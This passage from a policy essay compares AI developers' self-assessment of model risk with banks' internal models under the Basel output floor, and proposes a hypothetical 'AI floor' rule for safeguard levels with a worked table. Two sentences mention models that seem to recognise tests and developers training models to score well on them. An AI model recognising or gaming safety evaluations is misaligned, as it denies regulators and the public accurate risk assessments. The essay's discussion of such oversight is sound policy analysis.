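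Withdrawing the permission this way is fast but unstable. Cato reports that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation, after Anthropic, by its own account, had tested the model with officials and received assurances. Just Security's analysis suggests that courts would quickly stop a permit system that lacked plausible statutory backing. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system. A later administration could also easily drop the practice.

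Export controls also work only while the developer holds the model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, and anyone who has copied them can keep using them. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the US government only a narrow legal path to regulating such models. A government would have to require outside assessment of these models before release, because it could not recall the copies afterwards.

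### The case for self-assessment

Developers know their systems better than anyone else, just as banks know their borrowers best. They see training data, internal models and failed experiments months before outsiders could. When a test stops being informative, they can change it in a week, whereas a regulator might need a year of consultation.

Self-assessment has also produced more candour than sceptics expected. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he initially doubted the value of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a good deal it did not have to, some of it alarming. The company might have kept quiet about its eleven-month classifier gap if admitting it would have led to a fine or a ban. A regulator that takes over assessment could therefore get less information than it does now.

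The alternative to self-assessment may be worse in other ways too. The Center for American Progress worries that a president with secret standards could favour friendly companies, delay a competitor's model or demand political changes to what a model will say. Banks argued that the output floor was crude, but its terms were public.

Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that race. Even a firm that is sincere about the danger can have an interest in measuring it itself.

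Most arguments for self-assessment support having developers assess their models and publish the results, but give less support to letting those results decide which safeguards apply. Banks bound by the output floor still run their models, for lending decisions and for their supervisors. A government could likewise keep developers' risk reports while reducing their legal effect. Developers might still become less candid, which is a reason to treat faults that a company reports itself more leniently than faults an inspector finds.

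### How to keep the permission revocable

The banking case suggests that self-assessment is easiest to limit before anyone depends on it. The designs below are inferences from what did and did not last in banking, and none comes from an existing proposal for AI.

Permission to self-assess could expire unless a regulator renews it. That would shift the burden of argument from those who want to end self-assessment to those who want to keep it. The EU's temporary relief from the output floor shows how this can fail, since banks are already asking to make it permanent. For an expiry date to work, people have to believe that a fallback will be ready by then.

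Regulators could run a standard outside test alongside the developers' own from the start, before its results have any legal effect. The output floor already requires banks to do a similar double calculation. Two sets of results for the same AI models would show over time where developers' judgements differ from the test and which looks wrong. The outside test would have to be repeatable to serve as a benchmark. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reported.

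A law could also limit how far a developer's own assessment may lower its safeguards, as the output floor does for banks' capital. It could also specify the rule that applies when an assessment fails or a permission lapses. In June 2026 there was no such rule, so the government took the models off the market and then had to decide, without published criteria, when to allow them back. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. A fallback rule set in advance would give courts a standard for reviewing those restrictions.

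**A hypothetical AI floor.** Suppose a law defines four levels of safeguards. Level 1 allows an ordinary release, and level 4 keeps a model inside the company until outsiders have examined it. The developer assigns each model a level from its own assessment. A public testing body assigns a standard level from a fixed set of tests. The rule is:

Required level = max(developer's level, standard level − 1)

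The developer's judgement can lower the safeguards to one level below the standard level at most, and only for a year unless the regulator renews the permission. If the permission lapses, the safeguards can't be below the standard level. Where the tests give no usable result, because a model scores near the maximum or seems to recognise the tests, the law sets the standard level at 4.

| Model | Developer's level | Standard level | Required level | If the permission lapses |
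| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 (no usable result) | 3 | 4 |

For model B, the developer's risk estimate is low and the test result is higher, so the floor raises the final figure part of the way towards the test result. For model C, the developer's estimate is higher than the test result, and it counts in full. The proposed American cap on modelled trading risk would instead limit a bank's own estimate when it is the higher of the two.

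The example has the output floor's weaknesses and some of its own. Once the standard level binds, a developer gains nothing by proving that its model is safer than the tests suggest, but it does gain by training the model to do well on them, which could make the tests useless within a few months. Risk-weighted assets are amounts of money, so 72.5 percent of them is an exact amount, whereas the step from level 3 to level 4 may be far larger than the step from level 1 to level 2. Negotiators would bargain over the one-level allowance as they did over the last five percentage points of the output floor. The rule for model D would block many harmless releases if the tests saturated faster than the testing body could replace them.

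The EU could try the parallel test with the least disruption, because its high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 and no company yet has a lawful self-assessment to defend under them. If outside assessors and companies both assessed a sample of systems from then on, the Commission would have the evidence that Article 43 requires before it can extend outside assessment to the rest.
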